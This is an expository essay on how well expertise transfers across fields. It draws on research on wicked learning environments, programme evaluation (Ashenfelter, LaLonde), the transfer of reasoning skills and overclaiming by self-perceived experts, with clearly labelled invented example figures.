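*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) uses differences between tasks to explain why some psychologists had found that experts perform well and others had found that they perform poorly. The first group had mostly studied experts in fields like physics, where the objects of study are stable, and the second had mostly studied experts in fields like clinical psychology. Shanteau found evidence of good performance among physicists, mathematicians, astronomers, livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, who mostly judge things, and of poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors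 and intelligence analysts, who mostly judge what other people will do.

This comparison doesn't show how well an astronomer would select personnel, since the two jobs attract different people. Researchers may also have held the occupations to different standards. Kahneman and Klein point out that psychologists who admire experts usually compare them with their peers, while sceptics compare them with the best available formula, which is harder to beat.

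Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they do some parts of their jobs well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst can easily miss the difference, because both questions are about the same firm and a hunch based on skill feels the same as one that isn't. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

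Klein's impression was that the engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists he studied usually refused to judge matters outside their competence, perhaps because their errors had direct consequences. If that is typical, the structural engineer who recommended a rent cap is unusual. But Klein did not measure this, and his examples are of people deferring to neighbouring specialists, as when a structural engineer sends a client to a chemical engineer. An engineer who does this may still not think of rents as anyone's speciality.

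### A chemist, a founder and a finance minister

Suppose a chemist expects a reaction to convert 80% of her starting material, but it converts only 40%. She suspects that water has got into the solvent. The next morning she runs the reaction twice, once with the original solvent and once with dried solvent, and keeps everything else the same. By lunchtime she knows whether water was the problem. If it wasn't, she can test other possible causes, such as an impure reagent or a faulty thermometer, in the same way. Over a year she may make and correct hundreds of mistakes like this.

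A founder who sells accounting software raises his price from $20 to $30 a month and loses half his new customers. He notices within weeks, but he can't be sure the price was the cause, because a competitor may have launched a cheaper product that month. If his website gets enough visitors, he can show each one either price at random and get an answer nearly as good as the chemist's. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, urges engineers to build kind systems, and a software firm that tests its prices this way has built one.

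The founder can't test his largest decisions this way. He chooses once whether to sell to small shops or to banks, waits years for the result, and never sees how the company would have done with the other customers. Kahneman and Klein think many of the successes that business books credit to instinct owe more to luck than to genius. He may therefore have well-tested judgement about prices and almost untested judgement about strategy, while the company's growth makes him confident of both. If he moves into school reform, as Bill Gates did with his foundation's small high schools, he will wait years for the pupils to graduate.

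A finance minister proposes cutting payroll taxes because she expects firms to hire more people. Parliament takes six months to pass the cut, firms take another year to change their plans, and the statistical office later revises its employment figures. After two years, unemployment is no lower. The cut may have failed, or unemployment might have risen without it because exports fell. The central bank may also have raised interest rates partly in response to the cut. She can't rerun the two years without the cut, and she may make only a handful of decisions this large in her career. She may also have moved to another ministry by the time anyone has studied the results.

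A finance minister gets quick feedback on how voters and newspapers receive her budgets. With experience, she may therefore become very good at predicting how they will react to a tax cut without getting any better at predicting its economic effects.

Some questions chemists ask are harder to settle than the one about the solvent. When the chemist Linus Pauling recommended vitamin C for colds, he took up a question on which everyday experience misleads people. Colds go away by themselves, so nearly everyone who takes a vitamin pill when a cold is at its worst will soon feel better, whether or not the pill helps.

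### What makes societies different

A chemist can correct a mistake by repeating the reaction and changing one thing at a time. Governments seldom let anyone do that with a tax or a school system. Researchers mostly have to compare places that chose different policies, and those places usually differ in other ways that also affect the result. Statisticians call this confounding. It arises, for example, when cities adopt rent control because their rents are already climbing.

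The effects of a policy also spread through markets to people it doesn't directly cover. San Francisco's rent control raised rents in homes the law didn't cover. Comparing controlled homes with uncontrolled ones can't by itself reveal an increase that affected the whole market. The chemist doesn't have this problem, because what happens in one flask doesn't affect the next.

People also change their behaviour when they notice a policy. The economist Robert Lucas developed this point in 1976, and economists now call it the Lucas critique. Suppose a government notices that unemployment has tended to be lower in years of high inflation. This may have happened because firms mistook a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products, and hired more people to meet it. If the government then keeps inflation high to create jobs, firms will come to expect it and stop hiring in response.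 The old pattern was real, but it held only while firms didn't expect high inflation, whereas the stiffness of steel doesn't change when engineers start to rely on it.

Lucas's argument leaves room for useful predictions about policy, but it implies that a forecaster needs to know why people behave as they do and whether that reason will still hold after the policy changes. Some patterns of behaviour will last. If a tax makes petrol more expensive, people will probably still buy less of it after they learn that the tax is permanent, and they may then cut back further by buying smaller cars.

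A public prediction can also change what happens. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the example in 1936 of Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists who spread the prediction encouraged workers to organise, and their unions slowed this impoverishment. This was a self-defeating prophecy. Merton later described the opposite case, in which a false rumour that a bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. The outcome in either case does not show whether the forecaster originally understood the situation. Someone who correctly warns of a water shortage will appear to have been wrong if the warning persuades the town to use less.

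### A job-training scheme that seems to work

Officials can easily draw the wrong lesson even when their records are accurate. Suppose a city offers training to people who are out of work or badly paid, and fills the places by lottery because more people apply than it can take. The earnings below are invented.

| Average yearly earnings (invented) | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
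| Trainees | $20,000 | $12,000 | $19,000 |
| Applicants who lost the lottery | $20,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| Ordinary workers in the city | $29,000 | $30,000 | $31,000 |

The course raised trainees' earnings by only $1,000 each. They earned $12,000 in the year before the course and $19,000 in the year after it, but applicants who lost the lottery gained $6,000 without any training. The director of the scheme compares her trainees' earnings before and after the course, so she reports a gain of $7,000 each.

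Her mistake comes from the timing of applications. People look for training after they have lost a job or been ill, so the year before the course is usually worse than normal for them. Many would have found work again without the training. More experience won't correct the director, because the next trainees will also arrive at a low point and recover. After ten years she will have seen ten large gains and, like the typhoid doctor, will be more confident than when she started.

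A more careful analyst might compare the trainees with ordinary workers, whose earnings rose by $1,000 over the same period. Subtracting that from the trainees' $7,000 rise, a method economists call difference-in-differences, leaves a gain of $6,000. If the analyst starts from two years before the course instead, the trainees' earnings fell by $1,000 while ordinary workers' earnings rose by $2,000. The same calculation then gives an apparent loss of $3,000 per trainee, and neither estimate is close to $1,000.

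In 1972 the economist Orley Ashenfelter went to the US Department of Labor to direct an office that evaluated its programmes. Ashenfelter (2014), in *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the U.S. Department of Labor*, recalls that his office linked trainees' records to their Social Security earnings, a remarkable data set for the time. Trainees' earnings tended to fall sharply before they joined, a pattern economists call the "Ashenfelter dip" after a paper he published in 1978. The estimated benefit of training therefore depended heavily on which year he used as the "before" year. He concluded that assigning places at random was the only transparent and credible solution, and he remembers the proposal as very controversial. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, later used a large experiment to examine what trainees would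 have earned without their training, and also found that the simple comparisons failed.

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration offered disadvantaged Americans a job for 9 to 18 months, working in small crews with a counsellor. Its managers chose at random which qualified applicants got a place. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) compared the experiment's results with what economists would have estimated without it, to measure how far wrong such estimates could be.

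The women in the programme had been receiving welfare payments. Between 1975 and 1979 their average yearly earnings rose by $3,775, in 1982 dollars, but the control group's rose by $2,942. LaLonde put the programme's effect at $851 a year, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the effect look more than four times as large as it was. The programme cost about $9,100 per woman. An official who believed the larger figure would have expected the extra earnings to match that cost in under three years. At $851 a year it would have taken nearly eleven, even if the gain had lasted.

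LaLonde then set aside the control group and compared the trainees with people from two national surveys, using the standard statistical adjustments of the time. For men, the experiment showed a gain of $886 a year. The table gives some of the estimates economists could have reached with other comparison groups and methods.

| Men compared with | Later earnings only | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Growth in earnings | Adjusted for all recorded traits and earlier earnings |
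|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment's control group | $886 | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| Household heads in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| Men in the Current Population Survey | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |

No economist would have believed the largest errors. Household heads in the Panel Study earned about $19,000 in 1975, when the trainees earned about $3,000, so it is no surprise that the trainees still earned less after the programme. But adjusting for everything the surveys recorded seems careful, and it still makes a helpful programme appear harmful. The estimates for men are imprecise, and chance alone could have moved even the experimental figure by several hundred dollars. That uncertainty explains some of the spread, but far from all of it.

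LaLonde's most worrying comparison used a small group of women in the Panel Study who had received welfare in 1975 and were out of work when interviewed in 1976. They closely resembled the trainees in recorded characteristics, had earned about the same before the programme, and passed the checks economists use to decide whether a comparison is fair. Yet comparing the trainees with them overstated the programme's effect by about $2,100 a year. One possible reason is that the trainees had applied for a work programme, and the surveys did not record how much anyone wanted a job.

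This example suggests why a good laboratory scientist might misjudge such a scheme. In a laboratory, a before-and-after comparison is often sound. If a mixture has sat unchanged for a week and reacts as soon as the chemist adds a catalyst, she can be fairly sure that the catalyst caused the reaction. Years of success with such comparisons may lead her to trust them where they fail. But she also knows what a control is for, and might ask for a control group sooner than the director would.

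### What economists and sociologists can repair

If societies are this hard to learn from, economists and sociologists have also spent their careers in a wicked environment. This is largely a sound objection to their intuitions. Kahneman and Klein regard long-range political forecasting as close to impossible, partly because experienced specialists have done no better at it than newspaper readers. A labour economist's hunch about an untested training scheme may be little more reliable than the director's.

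The two conditions apply to intuition, which people acquire through practice, but the economist doesn't have to rely on hers. She can assign a policy by lottery and count the results. Systematic comparison can also reveal patterns too weak to notice from experience. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65, and worse in 8. The rules were often wrong too, but they used weak cues consistently, which people find hard to do. Such rules need many similar cases and stable conditions. Economists can often find the cases, but Lucas's argument gives reason to doubt that the conditions will stay stable.

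When economists can't hold a lottery, they look for events that divided people almost as arbitrarily, such as the 1994 change in San Francisco's rent law. They have also improved the methods that failed LaLonde's test. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reanalysed his data with modern techniques, which discard survey respondents who are unlike any trainee and compare the rest flexibly. Several of these techniques came close to the experimental answer on one widely used part of the data, but most of the estimates were still negative on LaLonde's original sample of men.

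Imbens and Xu also stress placebo tests. They used the same techniques to estimate the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before it had begun. The true effect was zero, but comparisons with the survey groups produced large negative estimates. This happened even in the part of the data where the techniques had seemed to work, so that success may have been partly luck. But when Imbens and Xu ran the test on a study of how lottery winnings affect people's work, which had six years of earlier earnings for each player, the results supported the comparison.

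This is real progress, and a placebo test could have shown the director that her comparison was unsound. But a researcher whose comparison fails the test still doesn't know what the programme did.

Random assignment has limits too. Suppose the trainees in the invented city took some of the jobs that losing applicants would otherwise have found. If both groups would have earned $18,500 without the scheme, the trainees would have gained $500 each and the others would have lost $500 each. With groups of equal size, the scheme would not have raised total earnings, but the lottery would still show a difference of $1,000. To detect the problem, researchers would have to compare whole towns with and without the scheme. Ashenfelter also raises the possibility that a government pays for training that private employers would have provided anyway.

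People also drop out of experiments. In the National Supported Work programme, interviewers reached only 72% of the trainees and 68% of the controls they tried to interview after 27 months, although LaLonde thought any resulting bias was probably small. Even a sound result may not apply elsewhere. The organisation that ran the programme found large benefits for women and almost none for young people who had left school early, so the average effect could differ in a city with different applicants.

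Sociologists can run experiments on some questions. For example, they have sent employers invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, to measure discrimination that employers might not admit to. But they can't randomly assign people a social class at birth. To explain why marriage has declined over fifty years, they have to combine surveys, interviews and comparisons between countries, each of which allows other explanations.

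The finance minister's economists face similar limits. They can study earlier payroll-tax cuts, or compare firms just above and below the size at which a cut applies. Neither method will show exactly what this cut did to the whole economy, because each earlier cut came at a different time and small firms may have hired people away from large ones. An economist who advises the minister on both job training and national tax policy may therefore have good evidence about training and weak evidence about tax.

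## Experiments on whether skill and training carry over

Psychologists use the term "formal discipline" for the idea that mastering one demanding system of rules helps people reason better about other things. Plato urged the "principal men of the state" to study arithmetic because he believed it made even dull people quicker. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) traces the idea through Roman grammar lessons and medieval logic to the teaching of Latin and Greek in later schools. If the idea is correct, an experienced chemist has something to add to a debate about tax even if she has never studied it.

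Around 1900, psychologists turned against the theory of formal discipline, which held that exercise strengthens memory and reasoning as it strengthens muscles. William James attacked the theory, and Edward Thorndike then tested it in experiments. In one, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, but the practice helped little when the sizes and shapes changed.

Modern research on mental exercise mostly supports Thorndike. Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues pooled experiments in which people learned chess or music, or did drills to improve their working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People who did the memory drills got better at similar memory tasks. But the average benefit of training to general reasoning or schoolwork was close to zero when researchers compared trainees with people who had spent the time on another engaging activity.

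Years of studying physics therefore probably don't improve a person's thinking on every subject. But a physicist who comments on taxes usually claims only that physics taught him how to handle evidence. Chess lessons don't teach that, so experiments on chess can't show whether he is right.

### Learning a principle and noticing where it applies

Principles can carry over to new tasks. In 1908, Charles Judd ran an experiment in which schoolboys tried to hit a target under water, and other researchers repeated it in 1941. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target isn't where it seems to be. Ballantyne describes the 1941 version, in which boys in Cincinnati fired BB guns. The experimenters explained refraction to one randomly chosen group and told the others only to try to hit the target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had heard the explanation needed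 fewer shots to hit it.

The connection was easy for these boys to see because they were still shooting at a target in water. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested a less obvious connection. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. Only a minority of them solved the doctor's problem without a hint, but most could solve it once the experimenters hinted that the story might help, which suggests that many had the idea they needed but had not thought to use it.

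Experts seem better than novices at applying old solutions to new problems within their own field. *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* (Schraagen, 1990) cites work by Laura Novick in which experts spontaneously used an earlier solution on a problem that looked different but had the same structure. Novices did not, because they remembered only the surface features of problems.

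People can also apply a method where it doesn't belong. In a study that Ballantyne cites, experimenters included an unanswerable question among middle-school pupils' ordinary mathematics problems: if a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, how old is the captain? About three-quarters of the pupils gave a number. One boy who answered 36 said it was easy because he only had to add. A physicist who treats an economy as a system settling into equilibrium may be making a better-informed version of this mistake or may have seen a real resemblance, and he can't determine which from his skill with the equations.

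Skill in pure logic carries over surprisingly badly. Suppose four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Checking the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it requires turning over A and 7, since only those could break the rule. Few people find this answer, but they do much better when the same logic concerns permission. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, about 60% of participants solved a version about needing to meet a condition before taking an action, compared with 20% for the cards. A university course in logic did not improve people's performance on such problems, but a brief lesson on how obligations work did.

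### What two years of graduate school change

Lehman and colleagues suspected that formal discipline works for rules people already half understand from everyday life, such as the rule that small samples can mislead. In earlier experiments, Nisbett and other collaborators had taught people this rule in short sessions. Training on one subject improved people's reasoning about quite different subjects as much as it improved their reasoning about the subject used in training.

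Lehman and colleagues studied whether ordinary education does the same. They tested students at the University of Michigan as they began graduate courses in 1983, and again at the start of their third year. The students who took both tests included 77 in law, 87 in medicine, 24 in psychology and 18 in chemistry.

One question describes a mayor who has appointed a crony as police chief and boasts that crime has since fallen by 12%. Students had to choose the fact that would most weaken his claim. The right answer is that crime fell by 18% in the two most comparable cities nearby. The mayor makes the same error as the director of the job-training scheme, who credited her course with a recovery that would mostly have happened anyway. Another question asks why baseball's leading batter has an average of about .450 after two weeks, although nobody has ever finished a season that high. The answer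 is that an average over only two weeks may be due to luck.

Psychology students improved greatly on questions like these. If their training had made no difference, a gain that large would turn up in fewer than one such study in 10,000. Medical students also improved clearly, but law students showed no reliable gain and chemists showed none. Familiarity with the test doesn't explain the improvement, because 129 other medical students took it twice, about six weeks apart, and scored no better the second time.

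The law students did improve on problems that share the logic of the four-card task, as did the psychology and medical students. Lehman and colleagues think the law students improved because legal training gives them practice in reasoning about permissions and obligations. The chemistry students again did not improve.

Because the study included only eighteen chemists, Lehman and colleagues repeated part of it at the University of California, Los Angeles, this time comparing first-year students with third-year students. They separated psychology students in fields such as social and clinical psychology from those in more laboratory-based fields, such as physiological psychology. The table gives each group's percentage of correct answers, adjusted for differences in admissions scores.

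| UCLA students | Statistics and method, 1st year | 3rd year | Card-type logic, 1st year | 3rd year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science psychologists | 40.5 | 64.2 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| Natural science psychologists | 47.4 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 36.1 |
| Chemists | 29.0 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 31.3 |

Only the rise in the top row is convincing. Chance could explain the other changes, including the apparent decline among the natural science psychologists, who numbered only 17 across the two years. But they did not improve even though they too had formal lessons in research methods. Lehman and colleagues suggest that they had less practice in applying those methods to everyday events. If so, a physicist who uses statistics daily on detector readings might still not think to use them when a mayor talks about crime.

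Medical students seem to get this practice. Their teachers at Michigan told them how often tests give false alarms, and asked whether they would "pay" for a particular test given a patient's symptoms. The chemistry students studied no statistics in their first two years and met few problems in which several possible causes were hard to separate.

Psychologists wrote the test and psychologists did best on it, so it may have favoured them. Lehman and colleagues reply that when they discussed items with statisticians and other specialists, those specialists overwhelmingly agreed with their answers. Students with higher admissions scores also tended to choose those answers, whatever their field. A more serious difficulty is that students choose their own subjects. People who go into psychology may be readier to learn this sort of reasoning than people who go into chemistry, and might have improved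 less if they had been assigned to chemistry.

Even so, these results are evidence against expecting a young chemist to be quicker than the director to ask for a control group. They don't show that chemistry does any harm. Among the Michigan students who took both tests, the chemists began roughly level with the others on statistics and method. Lehman and colleagues didn't test physicists or engineers, some of whom spend their careers working with noisy data.

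The students also had the relevant facts in front of them. Choosing the comparison with nearby cities from four options is easier than thinking of it during an interview, much as the tumour problem is easier with a hint. People may also learn to give better reasons without judging better. Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, taught people the rule about small samples and found that they reasoned more analytically about everyday problems, but bias disappeared only from their written justifications.

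### Chemists in charge of Soviet farming

In 1983 James Voss and colleagues asked accomplished scientists and undergraduates to imagine that they headed the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity, and to think aloud about how to raise it. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes the four groups: political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union; political scientists who specialised elsewhere, such as in Latin America; members of a chemistry department; and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

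Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few broad solutions. The chemists performed no differently from the undergraduates. Both spent little time working out the problem and produced long lists of specific remedies. Only the Soviet specialists backed their proposals with long chains of argument.

Voss (1990), in *Das Lösen schlecht strukturierter Probleme*, a review of research on loosely defined problems, gives examples of how specialists and novices answered. A specialist would typically begin with the history of the problem, including earlier reforms and why they had failed. He might then recommend much more capital investment because it would bring better transport, storage for the harvest and spare parts for tractors. He would explain why this should work, then raise an objection and answer it. A novice would suggest rotating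 the crops. The specialists saw such measures as details that a broader solution would take care of.

It isn't clear why the chemists did badly. Voss says they may have lacked knowledge of the subject or been unfamiliar with how political scientists approach problems. Schunn and Anderson add that the chemists may have had the general skills but too little knowledge to use them. The difference matters because a chemist who lacked only facts could learn them by reading about collective farms. The political scientists from other specialities knew less about the Soviet Union than the specialists did, yet they organised the problem in much the same way. The chemists therefore seem to have lacked something besides facts about Soviet farms, perhaps a general knowledge of how governments work.

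The comparison is also a little unfair to the chemists. The undergraduates were already taking a course on Soviet policy, so chemists who matched them may have done better than an ordinary adult would. No one found out whose plan would have grown more wheat. The researchers judged how people approached the problem, so a specialist's thorough, well-defended plan would rate above a chemist's correct fertiliser recommendation even if the specialist's plan would have failed. Voss acknowledges that loosely defined problems have no provably right answer and that a solution counts as good if experts in the field accept it, which won't reassure someone who doubts those experts. The experiment is good evidence that chemists think about farm policy differently from political scientists, but much weaker evidence that their advice is worse.

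Computer simulations partly avoid this difficulty because they produce countable results. Voss describes one in which Franz Reither asked people to improve life for 300 poor nomads in an invented North African country over twenty simulated years. Some participants had lived in a developing country for six to eight years, while others were graduates about to go to one. The experienced group considered more factors, made more decisions and achieved more population growth, which was one of the aims. But the population fell again under both groups in the last five years. These results also depend on the programmers' assumptions about how such a country would behave.

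Dietrich Dörner ran a similar experiment in which people acted as mayor of a simulated town with a watch factory, a bank and schools. Some did quite well. The usual mistakes were expecting steady growth when growth was accelerating, and following one chain of causes while missing side effects. People who lost control of the town planned less and looked only for evidence that they were right, and some blamed the experimenter for programming an impossible task.

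Voss and other colleagues later asked people about car prices, inflation and the government deficit. Some had taken one or two economics courses, and the rest had taken none. Some of those without economics courses had been to college and some had not. People who had been to college gave better answers, drawing more careful conclusions from what they knew, but the economics courses made no difference. This is the result most favourable to educated outsiders, though it also suggests that an introductory course won't make someone an insider. People who go to college already differ from those who don't, so college itself may not have caused the better answers.

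### Specialists a short distance from home

Skills seem to carry over better between closely related fields. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high school seniors fragmentary and inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fighting of the American Revolution, and asked them to explain what had happened. Only some of the historians specialised in American history. According to Ballantyne, all the historians asked who had written each document and what the writer wanted, and used the answers to decide whom to believe. The students judged the documents by their own experiences, which led them to make mistakes. The specialists in American history did best, but the other historians still outperformed the students.

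Schraagen found much the same among psychologists. He asked 19 people to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Four were experts on taste and the other senses, three had at least ten years' experience designing experiments on other subjects, and the rest were undergraduates and graduate students. The undergraduates talked for about five minutes, offered one design each and jumped between parts of the task in an order hardly distinguishable from random. The three researchers from other specialities talked for about thirteen minutes, offered three designs each on average and worked through the task in the same order as the taste experts, although they went back and forth more often.

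Other specialists, however, rated the taste experts' designs much higher. Schunn and Anderson say that researchers from outside the speciality produced designs that were perfectly logical but unlikely to work, for various practical reasons. Able outsiders can't easily detect this problem themselves because, like the engineer who recommended a rent cap, they can check their reasoning carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

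Schunn and Anderson studied how researchers use results as well as how they plan experiments. They asked four psychologists who studied memory, six who studied social behaviour or child development, and 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University to find out why people remember things better when they space out their study of them. Participants designed experiments on a computer, which supplied realistic results, and they could then design more. Schunn and Anderson concluded that psychologists share many general skills for designing and interpreting experiments, and that bright, motivated undergraduates lack many of them.

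This suggests that a child psychologist who moves into memory research will benefit from her experience, since both fields involve experiments on people. A chemist who moves into economic policy is making a much bigger change, and the chemists' results in Voss's study suggest that general research experience may not be enough.

### From physics to fiscal policy

Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy breaks the distance between two settings into nine dimensions, which helps to show how far these experiments are from the cases that matter in public life. The table applies each dimension to a hypothetical physicist who joins a government panel that must decide whether to cut income tax.

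| Dimension | The physicist on the tax panel | Distance or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of skill | General habits, such as testing a model against data; few of his specific procedures apply | Depends on how general the habit is |
| Change in performance | He needs to be more accurate, and not merely quicker or more systematic | Hard to measure |
| Demands on memory | Nobody tells him which of his skills to use | High |
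| Subject | From matter to taxpayers | Far |
| Physical setting | From a laboratory to a committee room | Moderate |
| Time | He trained decades ago but uses his skills every day | Near to moderate |
| Purpose | From explaining nature to choosing a policy | Far |
| Social setting | From colleagues who share his methods to members with rival interests | Far |
| Form of the task | Still mostly graphs, tables and written reports | Near |

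Gick and Holyoak changed the subject from war to medicine but kept almost everything else the same, including the room and the hour, and most people still needed a hint. The Michigan students had to apply their training after a longer delay and to everyday subjects, but a list of answers reduced how much they had to remember. The chemists who advised the Soviet ministry came closest to the physicist's situation because they worked on a new subject, for a new purpose and without hints. However, the researchers measured how the chemists approached the problem, not how accurate their answers were.

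Adding up the rows to get a score would be a mistake, because Barnett and Ceci did not say how much each dimension matters, and that probably depends on the skill. For example, the rule that small samples mislead seems to carry over to new subjects quite well, but a sense of which experiments are practical did not carry over even from one branch of psychology to another.

Most participants in these experiments were students, and the studies of experienced researchers included very few people. Schraagen's conclusions about experts outside their speciality are based on three people. Able professionals who are used to unfamiliar problems might do better than students, but famous professionals might do worse if success has made them less willing to ask for help.

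The tasks were also short. Schraagen's experts finished in about a quarter of an hour, whereas a physicist on a tax panel may have a year, a library and a staff of economists. The extra time and help should matter a good deal, since people in several of these experiments failed because they lacked a fact or hint that a knowledgeable colleague could have quickly supplied. But a physicist who answers a reporter's question while leaving a lecture has even less time than Schraagen's experts took.

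## Experiments on overconfidence and status

The physicist's hurried answer would do little harm if he told the reporter he was guessing and listeners believed him. Psychologists have tested how well people recognize what they don't know. Psychologists and economists have also changed the name or the political opinions attached to someone's work and measured how much people then trusted it.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

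Psychologists use the term "overclaiming" for claiming to know things one can't know, such as the meaning of a made-up term. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) reports a study in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "home equity", and the psychologists had invented the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, whatever their actual knowledge.

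Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, describes the explanation that Atir's team had in mind. Someone who knows real words such as "metabolic" will find the made-up term "meta-toxin" faintly familiar. If she is also sure that she knows biology, she may mistake that familiarity for a memory of the term.

Fradera's title goes too far, because self-perceived expertise predicted overclaiming. The same psychologists later combined 17 of their studies and found that real knowledge of a topic modestly protects against overclaiming it, according to a newsletter from the journal that published the work (OBHDP, 2024, *New article in OBHDP (September 11th, 2024)*).

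Some participants may have overclaimed to look clever. To discourage this, Atir and colleagues warned some people that the list contained invented terms. The warning made people more cautious, but those who felt expert still overclaimed more than the others.

Another experiment tested whether feeling expert causes overclaiming. The psychologists randomly assigned people to take an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. People who took the easy quiz came away thinking they knew more about geography, although it had taught them very little. They were then more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* gives the example of Cashmere, Oregon.

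Atir's team found that people who felt expert in biology claimed to know more about biology than they did. The link was specific to the subject, and this held even after the team allowed for people's general confidence in their own knowledge. The experiments don't show that a Nobel Prize has the same effect as a very easy quiz, because they didn't test whether feeling expert about physics makes anyone claim to know about wages. The subject-specific link is a reason to doubt that this happens automatically.

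The stakes were also low. Ticking "slightly familiar" beside "annualized credit" costs nothing and commits nobody to a view about tax.

### A little reading

An outsider may start to feel expert after learning a little about a new subject. *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) compared students who had taken an introductory finance class with students in a different class. The finance students claimed more familiarity with invented financial terms. They were more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even when money was at stake. A class on psychology and law had a similar effect, which was still visible two years later.

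Students choose their classes, so in two further experiments Atir and Dunning randomly assigned people to a short training on GPS or on something else. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident in their knowledge of real material the training didn't cover, even compared with people who scored the same on a test. Atir and Dunning attribute this partly to feeling more expert and partly to having a rough picture of the subject, into which people can fit unfamiliar terms.

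The participants were in a position close to that of a physicist who spends a summer reading thirty papers on the minimum wage. Before the summer, he might have told a reporter that he knew nothing about labour markets. Afterwards he knows more, but he may also overestimate by a wider margin how much of the subject he has covered. However, the participants were beginners learning one subject, and a scientist who has already seen how much larger his own field is than its textbook might be more cautious.

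A survey of researchers gives some support to that hope. Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017), in *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, asked people at Swedish universities what percentage they knew of everything there is to know, including what nobody has discovered yet, in parts of history, medicine, physics and psychology. In the second of their two surveys, 141 researchers with doctorates claimed to know 26% in their own discipline and 8% in the other three. First-year students claimed 16% and 9%. The researchers had an average of nineteen years' research experience, yet they claimed no more knowledge outside their discipline than the students did. Physics researchers claimed to know 4.5% in the other subjects.

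Nobody can measure "everything there is to know", so only the comparisons mean much. The comparisons are evidence against the idea that scientists generally believe their expertise extends everywhere. But only about one in five of those invited completed the survey, which did not cover economics or government. A physicist might also say he knows 4.5% of economics and still feel sure that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, because he thinks the part he knows includes the answer.

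### Being sure and wrong

Experts can misjudge their own knowledge even within their own fields. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared the confidence of experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers than non-experts were. But when experts were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong, and sometimes more confident.

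The two findings can both be true because experts are wrong less often. The invented figures below show how, and what would happen if an expert were just as confident in a field where she was no more accurate than a layperson.

| Invented figures | Correct answers out of 100 | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 50 | 64% | 60% | 62% | 12 points |
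| Expert in her own field | 80 | 85% | 75% | 83% | 3 points |
| Same expert in a distant field, equally confident | 50 | 85% | 75% | 80% | 30 points |

In her own field, an expert's confidence nearly matches her accuracy because she has few wrong answers to be confident in. In a distant field, she is no less accurate than a layperson but much more overconfident. Han and Dunning tested people only in their own fields, so their results can't show whether an expert's confidence stays this high outside her field.

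### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Many people attribute outsiders' overconfidence to the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic, then asked them how they compared with the others. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of participants but thought they had done better than 62%. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills needed to produce a right answer are often those needed to recognise one, so people who lack them can't see their own mistakes. If that is so, a physicist new to economics may not know enough to notice that his answer is weak.

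Critics reply that much of the pattern is a statistical artefact. If none of the students had any idea how well they did and all guessed the 60th percentile, those in the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, would overrate themselves by about 48 points. Those in the top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underrate themselves by about 28. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the weakest students knew no less about how they did than the strongest.

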